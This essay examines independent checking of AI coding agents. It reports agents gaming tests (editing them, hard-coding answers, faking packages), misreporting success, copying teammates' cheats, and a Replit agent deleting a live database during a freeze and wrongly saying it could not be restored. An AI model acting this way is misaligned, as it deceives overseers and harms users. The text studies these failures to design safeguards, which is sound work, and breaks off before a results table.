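# Independent auditing and separation of duties in building and evaluating automated systems

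## What separation of duties means and why producers are not left to certify their own work

Separation of duties is the practice of dividing a task so that no single party can both do the work and approve it. Bookkeepers and banks relied on it long before computers, and software engineers adopted it for systems whose failure could kill people or lose large sums of money. The issue has returned because AI agents now both write software and test it. These agents are programs built on a language model that can edit files, run commands and carry out jobs with many steps.

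*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Suppose a company gives an agent a written description of a payments service, and one line requires that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. The agent writes the code and some tests, runs the tests, fixes whatever fails, and reports that every test passes and the service is ready for release. The report is honest, and one test does send the same payment twice in a row and find a single transaction. But no test covers a connection that drops after the money has moved, and when a customer's phone retries in that situation, the service charges the customer twice.

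The report is evidence that the program runs and does what the agent expected in the situations the agent thought of. It is much weaker evidence that the program does what the company asked for, because the agent picked the situations and decided what counted as a right answer. This is self-validation, in which the implementer's own tests and reports serve as the evidence that its work is correct. The implementer is the person, team or AI agent that produces the work being checked, and a checker is any other party that examines it. Self-validation can fail because the implementer shapes the code to fit the tests, because the code and tests reflect the same misunderstanding, or, as here, because the tests miss a case.

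All of this can happen even when the implementer is honest. NASA's Office of Inspector General holds that software developers have "an inherent conflict in proving that their software works as intended". A NASA software handbook gives a more psychological reason: people find it hard to step outside their own team and ask what they got wrong, and an in-house verification team is still part of the team. The handbook adds that even on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, problems came to light well into operations. It is unclear whether AI agents have a similar difficulty, but either way, whatever led the agent to overlook the dropped connection while coding can lead it to overlook the same thing while testing.

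### From the ledger to the two-key lock

In bookkeeping, a clerk who opens the post, banks the cheques and keeps the ledger can pocket a cheque and leave it out of the books, and nothing will look wrong. If a second clerk keeps the ledger from a list of what came in the post, and a third compares it with the bank statement, the first clerk can't steal a cheque without an accomplice. The other clerks may also catch honest mistakes.

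A separate check can greatly reduce errors. If a clerk gets 5 entries in 100 wrong and the person comparing the records misses 1 error in 10, then 5 wrong entries in 1,000 remain. This assumes that the checker's misses are unrelated to the causes of the clerk's errors, so more errors will remain if both people work from the same smudged invoice.

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "separation of privilege" and crediting Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance in 1973. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the weapons system that fires a nuclear missile only when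 two people both give the correct command. In software, the equivalent might be a release system that needs one key from the developer who wrote a change and another from a reviewer.

The protection depends entirely on different parties controlling the author's and reviewer's accounts. An AI agent with the passwords to both can approve its own work, even when the approval system is working as designed.

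Clark and Wilson (1987) argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses care more about whether their records are right than about who can read them. Military computer security at the time was mostly about who could read secrets. In their scheme, users can change important data only by running approved procedures, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data.

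They then split the rules for such a system into two groups. The computer can apply enforcement rules by itself. It authenticates each user, blocks any change that bypasses an approved procedure, and refuses any combination of user, procedure and data that is not on the list. Certification rules need human judgement, because somebody has to establish that each procedure is correct, that it writes enough to an append-only log for a reader to reconstruct what happened, and that the list divides the work. One of the enforcement rules bars anyone who can certify a procedure from running it.

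When a company buys office supplies, one employee authorises the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth releases the payment once the records agree. An employee who held all four jobs could pay her own shell company for goods that never arrived. The computer can stop employees from running procedures they are not assigned, but it cannot detect that a careless manager has given one person two of the jobs under two user names, so someone must also certify the list of assignments.

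Computer scientists and auditors met that October to discuss the paper, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the meeting. Nash and Poland did not accept the rules as complete. They described a commercial product, widely used to protect financial transactions, that had a sensible separation of duty but did not meet the Clark and Wilson rules. They were also interested in "dynamic" separation, where a person may take either role but not both on the same transaction. Most software teams work in roughly this way, with engineers reviewing each other's changes but not approving their own.

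### How separate the checker has to be

Requiring someone else to check the work leaves open how independent of the producer that person must be. For software, the standard answer comes from Standard 1012 on verification and validation, published by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers whole systems and hardware as well as software, but the definitions below come from the superseded 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005). They distinguish three kinds of independence.

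Technical independence means the checkers did not help develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools, or at least test any tools they share with the developers for faults that could hide errors in the software. Managerial independence means the checkers belong to an organisation separate from the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine and how, and can send their findings to programme management without the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot block an unwelcome investigation by withholding funds.

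A checker can have one kind and lack another. IEEE sorts the common arrangements like this:

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation does the checking | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | The lead contractor runs development and also selects the checkers | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
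| Internal | The developer's own organisation checks, preferably with other staff | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff check mainly that the team follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

In the modified form, the checkers have technical independence but not full managerial independence. They have their own staff and budget and form their own opinion, but they report to the contractor whose work they are judging.

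NASA had a weakness of this kind before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the shuttle's booster rockets, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of Science and Engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found a "lack of independence from the producer of hardware". It found that nobody had thought to invite a safety or quality engineer to the teleconference with the booster's manufacturer on the eve of the launch. The commission also blamed staff cuts and a failure to analyse data that the quality office already had. To fix the reporting line, NASA set up a safety office under an associate administrator, in answer to a recommendation that the office's head report directly to the head of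 the agency.

In the integrated form, the checkers have their own employer and funding, but their technical independence is weak because they sit with the developers, read unfinished work and join the developers' reviews. This makes feedback fast, but the checkers may gradually come to see the problem as the developers do, including where the developers are wrong.

Checkers can also lack financial independence. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* explains that a central directorate funds the agency's independent verification programme, but that projects may also pay for services directly. Checkers paid by a project can keep their own methods and chain of command, but a project manager who is short of money may be able to end their work early. Central funding may also be insufficient. In fiscal 2014, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, the agency picked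 17 projects for independent verification and could afford 13.

More independence is not always the better choice. IEEE notes that internal checkers already know the system, and it reserves the classical form mostly for software whose failure could cause deaths, the loss of a mission or very large financial losses. In IEEE's table, "embedded" refers to the developer's own staff, whereas an embedded evaluator at an AI company is an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. That role is nearer to IEEE's integrated form.

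Sion and April apply the three kinds of independence to AI agents. Technical independence means that the checking agent does not see the implementer's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may also run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the implementer's own control loop does not start, configure or stop the checker. A reviewer lacks this independence if the implementer launches it and can relaunch it until it approves. Financial independence becomes independence of incentives, which means that a checking agent should not be rewarded for the implementer's success.

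### Specifications, tests and oracles

A checker needs something to check against. The specification is the written statement of what the system must do, and it is only one of four things that have to line up. Sion and April, borrowing from the requirements engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, write $R$ for what the people paying for the system need, $S$ for the specification, $W$ for assumptions about the world the system will run in, and $P$ for the program. Development has gone right when

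$$P \models S \quad\text{and}\quad S \wedge W \models R.$$

The symbol $\models$ means roughly "is enough to guarantee". The program has to satisfy the specification, and the specification together with the assumptions has to guarantee what people need. In the payments case, $R$ is the requirement that customers never pay twice for one purchase, $S$ includes the line about retries, and $W$ might include an assumption that each retry carries the same order number as the original payment. If the phone app issues a new number for each retry, the program can meet its specification and still charge people twice.

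Engineers distinguish verification from validation. According to NASA's overview, verification checks whether we are building the product right, and validation checks whether we are building the right product. Tests that a checker derives from the specification address only verification.

A test consists of an input, such as "send a payment, cut the connection, send it again", and a test oracle, which defines the correct result, here "exactly one transaction on record". An oracle is false if it rejects correct behaviour, for instance by requiring a particular error message on the retry when the specification leaves the wording open.

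Visible tests are those the implementer can see while working, and hidden tests are those that somebody withholds from it. If both sets come from the same specification, then comparing them shows how far visible success overstates correctness. Sion and April define the evaluation gap as

$$\Delta_{\text{eval}} = \Pr[P \text{ passes the visible tests}] - \Pr[P \text{ passes the hidden tests}].$$

If 95 programs in 100 pass the visible tests and 70 pass the hidden ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. The reliability of this figure depends on the hidden tests. If some of them require behaviour that the specification didn't define, the gap grows through no fault of the implementer.

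### Checking a program and auditing a claim

The checks described so far test whether an artefact, such as a program, works. An audit usually examines a claim or an organisation instead, to find out whether a report is true or whether people followed the procedures they say they follow.

IEEE describes inspections and audits separately. In an inspection, a small group of peers checks a piece of work for defects, and the author takes part but does not lead. In an audit, auditors gather evidence on whether a process and its products conform to regulations, standards, plans and specifications, and report the major deviations.

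Whether a program works is a separate question from whether its producer's claims about it are true. Suppose the company with the payments service announces that it ran 400 tests on the release version and that all of them passed. If it ran the tests on an older version, the announcement is false, even though the service might work flawlessly. The announcement could also be true and the service might still charge people twice. More testing would not expose a false announcement. Somebody has to check the records to find out which version was tested, when, and what happened to any failures.

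The organisation under audit is the auditee. A separate unit of the auditee carries out an internal audit, and an outside body carries out an external audit. An outside auditor is not necessarily independent. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, has rules in *ET Section 100* that treat a financial auditor's independence as impaired if the auditor holds any direct financial interest in the client.

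Each of these controls covers something that the one before it leaves unchecked. Tests from a separate author catch what the implementer did not think to try, but they exercise only some of the program's behaviour. A reviewer who reads the code can notice a missing case that no test reaches. Both depend on custody of the evidence, which includes the tests, the program that scores them and the logs, because an implementer that can rewrite the tests or delete a failed run can defeat any tester or reviewer. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a clever attacker can undo a system's internal records of tampering. Internal auditors check whether the testing, review and custody followed the organisation's rules, but they work for the same top management as everyone else. External auditors are outside that management, but according to IEEE, whoever initiates an audit selects the audit team and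 decides how independent it must be, and the initiator may be the developer.

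## How work goes wrong when the producer also does the checking

The three failures of self-validation look the same in the implementer's report, because every test passes. The payments service can suffer all of them.

### Three failures in one payments service

Suppose the company gives the agent a visible test that sends the same $20 payment twice within a second and passes if only one transaction is recorded. A proper solution would store each order number and compare new payments with it. The agent tries this but gets it wrong, so it adds a rule that drops any payment made within two seconds of another by the same customer for the same amount. The test passes. A customer whose phone retries after half a minute still pays twice, and a customer who quickly buys two $20 tickets pays for only one.

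Here the agent satisfied the measure of success without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. It doesn't require intent to deceive. Sion and April point out that far more programs pass a small set of tests than satisfy the whole specification. If passing the tests ends the job, the agent has no incentive to satisfy the rest of the specification.

The problem is different when the code and its tests share a misreading. Suppose the agent writes all the tests itself and takes "retrying" to mean a repeat within the same login session. Its code remembers order numbers until the customer logs out, and its test sends the payment twice in one session. The test passes because it relies on the same misreading as the code. But if the app crashes and the customer logs in again before retrying, the service charges her twice. The agent could write many more tests without finding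 this error if they all used the same definition of a retry.

The code can also be correct while the tests cover too little. Suppose the agent ties order numbers to the customer rather than the session, so that retrying an order after a new login is harmless, but none of its tests logs out between the two attempts. Six months later, another developer moves the order numbers into the session to make the service faster. Every test still passes, but customers who log in again and retry an order are charged twice. The tests missed the error because they covered only what the agent had thought of.

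### What the evaluation gap picks up

There are two ways to count the evaluation gap between visible and hidden tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compute it for a single program $c$:

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{hidden}}(c),$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests in that set that the program passes. Sion and April count programs instead, and a program passes a set only if it passes every test in it.

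Gaps from different studies can be compared only if they are calculated in the same way. In a made-up example, a payments service passes all 40 visible tests and 45 of 50 hidden ones, so its gap is $40/40 - 45/50 = 0.10$, or 10 percentage points. If ten services all score like this, the average gap is still 10 points. By Sion and April's count it is 100 points, because all ten pass the visible set and none passes the whole hidden set.

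The gap also doesn't reveal every failure. The two-second rule would produce a gap if a hidden test waited longer before retrying, and the session mistake would produce one if whoever wrote the hidden tests had read the specification correctly. But the service with correct code and thin tests has a gap of zero, because its code has no faults yet.

Sion and April found this problem in a preregistered study, meaning one whose plan they fixed in advance. They had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, five times each. All 15 programs passed every visible and hidden test. Sion and April also ran the agent's own tests on 46 faulty versions of the services they had prepared, each with one small error that the visible tests miss. The agent's tests caught about 85% of the faults. On the documents and payments service, they never caught the fault that tied a payment's identifying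 key to the login session instead of the user. The agent had coded that point correctly in every run but never tested it.

A strong agent with a precise specification showed neither reward hacking nor a shared misreading. But the services were small, and Sion and April suggest that larger tasks or stronger pressure to pass might bring out the other failures.

### Tests that contradict the specification

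When an agent's buggy code passes the tests, it's often hard to tell whether the agent aimed only to pass them or tried to do the job and failed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests for existing programming tasks so that they conflict with the written specification. One version changes a single expected answer, say from 2 to 3, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Agents are told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass counts as a shortcut.

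Each version has 103 contest-style problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 bug-fixing tasks in real open-source projects from another, SWE-bench. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered answer. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that behaved differently when it detected a test, or that made wrong answers count as equal to right ones.

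Small changes in the setup had large effects on how often models cheated. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain. On the bug-fixing tasks, stricter wording only lowered its cheating rate from 66% to 54%. Adding an option to hand the task to a human lowered GPT-5's rate further, to 9%, and lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating from 33% to 38%.

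Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which is the opposite of what I would expect. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a harder task the agent may need more time to understand the code before it can find even a shortcut.

It is sometimes debatable whether a model cheated to pass a test. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to fix a database tool that relied on outdated setting names, but passing the altered test required using the outdated name. The model kept giving the old name priority and justified this as backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task, even though the experiment was built to separate reward hacking from misreading.

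### Agents that invent a missing package

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studied agents that had to set up somebody else's code by installing its dependencies (the outside packages it needs) and running its tests. Matter built small projects that each needed a package the agent could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests.

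In SetupX, an existing system running the model Qwen3.5-Plus, the agent wrote a fake in all 16 runs where no rule forbade it. Programmers often write stand-ins for parts they don't have, so the more serious problem is that SetupX mostly reported these runs as successful, even though it has separate agents for checking the setup.

Matter then added an explicit rule against fabricating the package to the prompt, and stated that the correct outcome was to report that setup was impossible. Agents still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. In one run the agent recalled the rule, tried to reach the private server, recalled the rule again, and wrote the fake package anyway, calling it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". When the rule was in the project's guide for contributors instead, agents fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs, and many never opened the file.

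To compare safeguards, Matter built a simpler agent and ran it 16 times per condition on two such projects:

| Safeguard | Fabricated, Qwen3.5-Plus | Fabricated, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also names fake packages | 14 | 3 |
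| That fuller policy and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction, reporting tool, and the run ends on a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither a reporting tool nor a general policy helped by itself. Naming the forbidden behaviour and giving the agent a clear alternative did work. With the direct instruction alone, the 13 Qwen runs that did not fabricate anything continued until they hit the step limit, without the agent reporting that the job was impossible.

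The last combination also stopped fabrication in SetupX, once the agent could report a problem through a built-in tool. In another system, Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still ended with passing tests after the same change. The number fell to zero only when Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt and removed a reminder, sent after every step, to pass the tests. With 16 runs per condition and two models, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the drop from 16 to 0 is very unlikely to be.

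### How a shortcut spreads through a team

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so a shortcut taken by one agent can spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on problems from ImpossibleBench. Each agent is one model session, counted again in each round, and about 16,000 of them ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Every agent was told not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and could stop and explain instead.

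Working alone, 7% of agents broke the rule. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% broke it in the first round, when the shared record was still empty, so they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Many automated release systems accept code on this basis. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who had an empty record and did not see it.

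When the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

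Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or the record may simply give agents that couldn't get past the faulty test a method for doing so. The experiments support both explanations. Agents copied identical code much more often when it was labeled "accepted", which suggests they treated the label as permission. But many also copied rejected code, which permission can't explain and which fits the idea that they lacked a method.

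Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating was more likely to carry over when agents stayed in one conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of these agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

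Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team chat. When agents could see one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The results varied a lot by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Ranking developers on this basis would be premature, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

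### When an honest solution exists

Zhong and colleagues, Vaid, and Matter all studied agents that had no honest way to pass. Their percentages apply to that situation and don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have a solution.

Each of the 30 tasks in SpecBench has visible tests and hidden tests. The tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines, and each comes with a reference program that passes every test. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test combines all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so the hidden tests should not add new requirements.

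Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with several coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Nearly all the runs reached close to full marks on the visible tests, but many scored much lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the outer program chose which version to improve next. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones. The gap also grew with the size of the task. The cutoff for the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

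The most blatant case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex produced one that translated nothing and instead recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent discarded it because the fake had a higher visible score. A process that keeps whatever scores best can therefore select a program that cheats the tests, even if most of the agent's code is genuine.

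Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, each feature worked alone but failed when combined with others. One database scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had created. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap", which seems too strong, since some of it is probably lack of ability. When they added visible tests of combined features, the database task's gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the tests covered it. On the compiler task, though, adding visible tests widened the gap by 25 points. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, but does not identify the cause.

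*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports suspicious behaviour during model training that was not set up to provoke cheating. An automated review of a model called Qwen-Turbo working on software tasks flagged fitting code too closely to the visible tests in 30% of runs, tampering with the evaluation scripts in 8%, and fetching an existing solution in 4%. These behaviours can lead to reward hacking, but the review does not establish that each one did.

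Most of the shortcuts were associated with lower success rates. The model solved 60% of tasks overall, but 52% in runs that overfitted to the visible tests and 41% in runs that tampered with the evaluation scripts. Runs that fetched an existing solution did better, at 72%. Agents may try shortcuts mainly on tasks they are already failing, so we can't conclude from the lower rates that shortcuts hurt their chances.

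The team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's actions during training. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved through a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Shortcuts had therefore been common even when honest solutions existed. The rates may be different for a developer using a finished product, because training rewards a model for passing tests.

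None of these studies isolates the shared misreading. A low score on the hidden tests could come from a misreading, a shortcut or a lack of skill. To measure the misreading, researchers would need to give agents specifications they tend to misunderstand, then check whether the agents' own tests repeat the misunderstanding.

### When the report itself is false

In all three failures, the implementer can truthfully say that its tests passed, but an implementer can also report something untrue. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a Replit AI agent that builds applications from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent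 had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters, and Lemkin's side had not realised that development and live use shared a single database.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. It is unclear whether the agent made up its answer or did not know what the system could do. Either way, Lemkin was relying on the agent that caused the damage to tell him whether he could repair it. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of what went wrong, because it came from the same agent.

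According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had complained before the deletion that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and misreporting a unit test, which checks one small part of a program. Those claims rest on his own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and improve its restore function.

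Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI would not have prevented the deletion, but that he would have challenged the agent's account of it. The account was easy to challenge because he could test it by pressing a button. Checking a claim that a payments service handles every retry correctly takes much more work.

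## Keeping the test writer apart from the implementer

If an implementer's own tests are weak evidence, an obvious remedy is to have another party write the tests. Researchers first tried this to get better code. CodeT generates tests and ranks candidate programs by how well they agree with those tests, and AgentCoder has a separate agent design the tests. Both write their tests from the task description alone, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024).

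Sion and April want to use tests as evidence for a release decision, which is more demanding than using them to rank programs. A few wrong tests may do little harm to a ranking, but in a release check, one wrong test can block a correct program, and one missing test can let a double charge through. Their procedure involves an implementer, a test writer (which they call the verifier) and a human who makes the decisions.

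### Agreeing on what to demonstrate

Before anyone writes code, the human approves a document that Sion and April call a Verification Contract. An agent can draft it from the specification. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees, which are claims specific enough to be proved false, and the evidence each guarantee needs. For example, if the requirement is that users can read only their own documents, one guarantee is that no request by user A returns a document belonging to user B, whether A opens it directly, searches for it or exports a list. The contract also lists points the specification leaves unclear as open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything.

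Approving the contract first stops the implementer from choosing afterwards which claims to prove. It is also the main chance before release to notice that the specification requires the wrong thing, because all the later tests are based on the same text. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its clients send. The agent made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test by recomputing the benchmark's predictable values instead of saving them.

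A separate test writer with the same specification could easily have missed this too. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding reviewing agents cannot remove the risk when they all work from the same incomplete documents. A human reading a contract might have spotted the omission, or might have found the requirement too obvious to mention. Sion and April's experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because they gave the test writers the specification directly and never tried the contract.

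### Writing tests without seeing the code

The test writer then receives the specification, the contract and the program's public interface, meaning the names of its operations and what they accept and return. It does not see the implementer's code, tests or reasoning. In the payments service, the interface would show that an operation takes a customer, an order number and an amount, but not that the code discards order numbers at logout. This rule guards against the shared misreading, because the test writer has no reason to keep every retry within one login session unless it independently misreads "retrying" in the same way.

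Huang and colleagues measured how seeing the code affects test writing by having 11 language models write tests for short programming problems. They counted a test as correct if it accepted a correct program. When the models saw the task description and correct code, 73.9% of their tests were correct, compared with 47.1% when the code was faulty and about 72% when they saw only the description. Seeing faulty code therefore lowered the share of correct tests by about 25 percentage points, while seeing correct code barely raised it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The models were also less easily misled by code they had written themselves, which is some evidence against the idea that authors are always the worst people to test their own work.

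In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 real changes to three open-source Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They then had a language model write tests for each change from the old code and the faulty new code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

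In the payments service, a fault-enforcing test would require a second transaction when a customer logs in again and retries. A developer who later fixed the double charge would see that test fail and might conclude that the fix was wrong. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault several changes later. Such tests are likely because test generators usually keep revising a test until it passes on the existing code.

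Hiding the code only while choosing the expected result may be enough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes a method that keeps a generated test's inputs, then asks a model to supply the expected result from the written description, without the faulty program in the prompt. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), expected results written this way matched the requirement more closely than they matched the system's actual behaviour, but they carried over to new cases only to a limited extent.

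The test writer may look at the code only after it has finished and frozen its tests. Otherwise, if a test and the program disagreed, it could change the test to match the program. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes an agent that did this while checking its own work. The agent, running Kimi K3, had to calculate the stress in a material. Its test contained the right answer but its code gave a wrong one, so it replaced the right answer in the test with a calculation that matched the code.

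*Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the two agents have separate job queues and share no conversation. It calls this "not formal independence", partly because both agents may receive the same incomplete contract.

### Testing the tests with small faults

In the second phase, the test writer can read the code but not change it. It can add tests but cannot alter the frozen ones. This phase guards against tests that cover too little. The code may contain a branch that the specification does not mention or imply, such as separate handling of payments above a certain amount, and a test writer that has never seen the code has no reason to test it.

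The main tool is mutation analysis, which makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether the tests notice. Each changed program is a mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails on it, and otherwise it survives. Suppose the payments service uses these three lines to decide whether a customer can have a refund:

```python
def can_refund(paid, refunded, request):
    left = paid - refunded
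    return request <= left
```

Suppose there are two tests. A customer who paid $20 and has had nothing back can get $5, and the same customer cannot get $25. Both tests pass, and between them they run every line. Now consider three mutants:

- Replacing the last line with `return True` lets anyone have any refund. The second test fails, so this mutant is killed.
- Replacing `<=` with `<` refuses a full refund. Both tests still pass, so it survives.
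- Replacing `-` with `+` lets customers collect refunds repeatedly. It also survives, because neither test involves an earlier refund.

The surviving mutants show which tests are missing. Testing that a customer can get back the full $20 kills the second mutant, and testing that a customer who has already had $15 back cannot get another $10 kills the third.

Some mutants can't be killed. If refunds never exceed the payment, replacing `paid - refunded` with its absolute value changes nothing, so no test could tell the two programs apart. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the mutation score:

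$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants made} - \text{equivalent mutants}}.$$

The two original tests score 1 out of 3, and all four together score 3 out of 3. No general method can identify every equivalent mutant, so researchers approximate. Charoosaei and colleagues kept a mutant only if a language model could write a test that distinguished it from the original. Sion and April excluded any mutant that none of their visible or hidden tests detected.

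The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores its test-writing tasks partly by mutation, and the stronger models wrote fewer but more precise tests on these tasks. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies, of which only 35 evaluated whether the generated tests detect faults and 20 used mutation analysis.

In this phase the test writer can also use fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input. A fuzzer that detects crashes doesn't rely on a model to determine the right answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists fuzzing with proof checkers and code analysers as tools that judge a program against something other than the model's own expectations. But a double charge doesn't cause a crash, so finding one still requires a test with a correct oracle.

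### Returning a counterexample instead of the test

When a test fails, the test writer sends the implementer a counterexample: the steps that caused the failure, what the program did, and the guarantee it broke. For the payments service, this might be that retrying a payment after it timed out recorded two transactions, when there should have been one. The implementer never receives the test's code, so it is less able to write a program that only satisfies the tests. The test writer does not suggest a fix either, because a test writer who repairs the code becomes a second implementer, with the same interest in seeing the repair pass.

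The implementer fixes the program and the test writer runs all the frozen tests again. In the experiment they could do this at most three times. Under the procedure, any guarantee still broken goes into the final report. The implementer may also reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification, which offers some protection against false oracles.

A counterexample still reveals one failing case, so an implementer could add a special rule for that exact payment and pass the same test next time. Property-based tests make this harder because they check a general property, such as "however often a customer sends an order, there is one transaction", against many generated inputs.

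At the end, the human receives a report that gives the status of each requirement and lists what nobody checked, such as what happens when two retries reach different servers at the same time. Sion and April leave out an overall score because there is no established way to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number.

### What Sion and April found

Sion and April tried out the two testing phases in their preregistered study of three small services with ten requirements each. They wrote the documents and payments service themselves and planted 14 of the 46 faults in it. To avoid relying only on faults of their own design, they had two models that were not under test write the other two services. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service with 17 faults, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service with 15.

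They compared the implementer's own tests, from five runs per service, with tests from four separate test writers, each starting in a fresh conversation. Three of them ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, like the implementer, and the fourth ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first four columns of figures give the share of planted faults that each set of tests caught:

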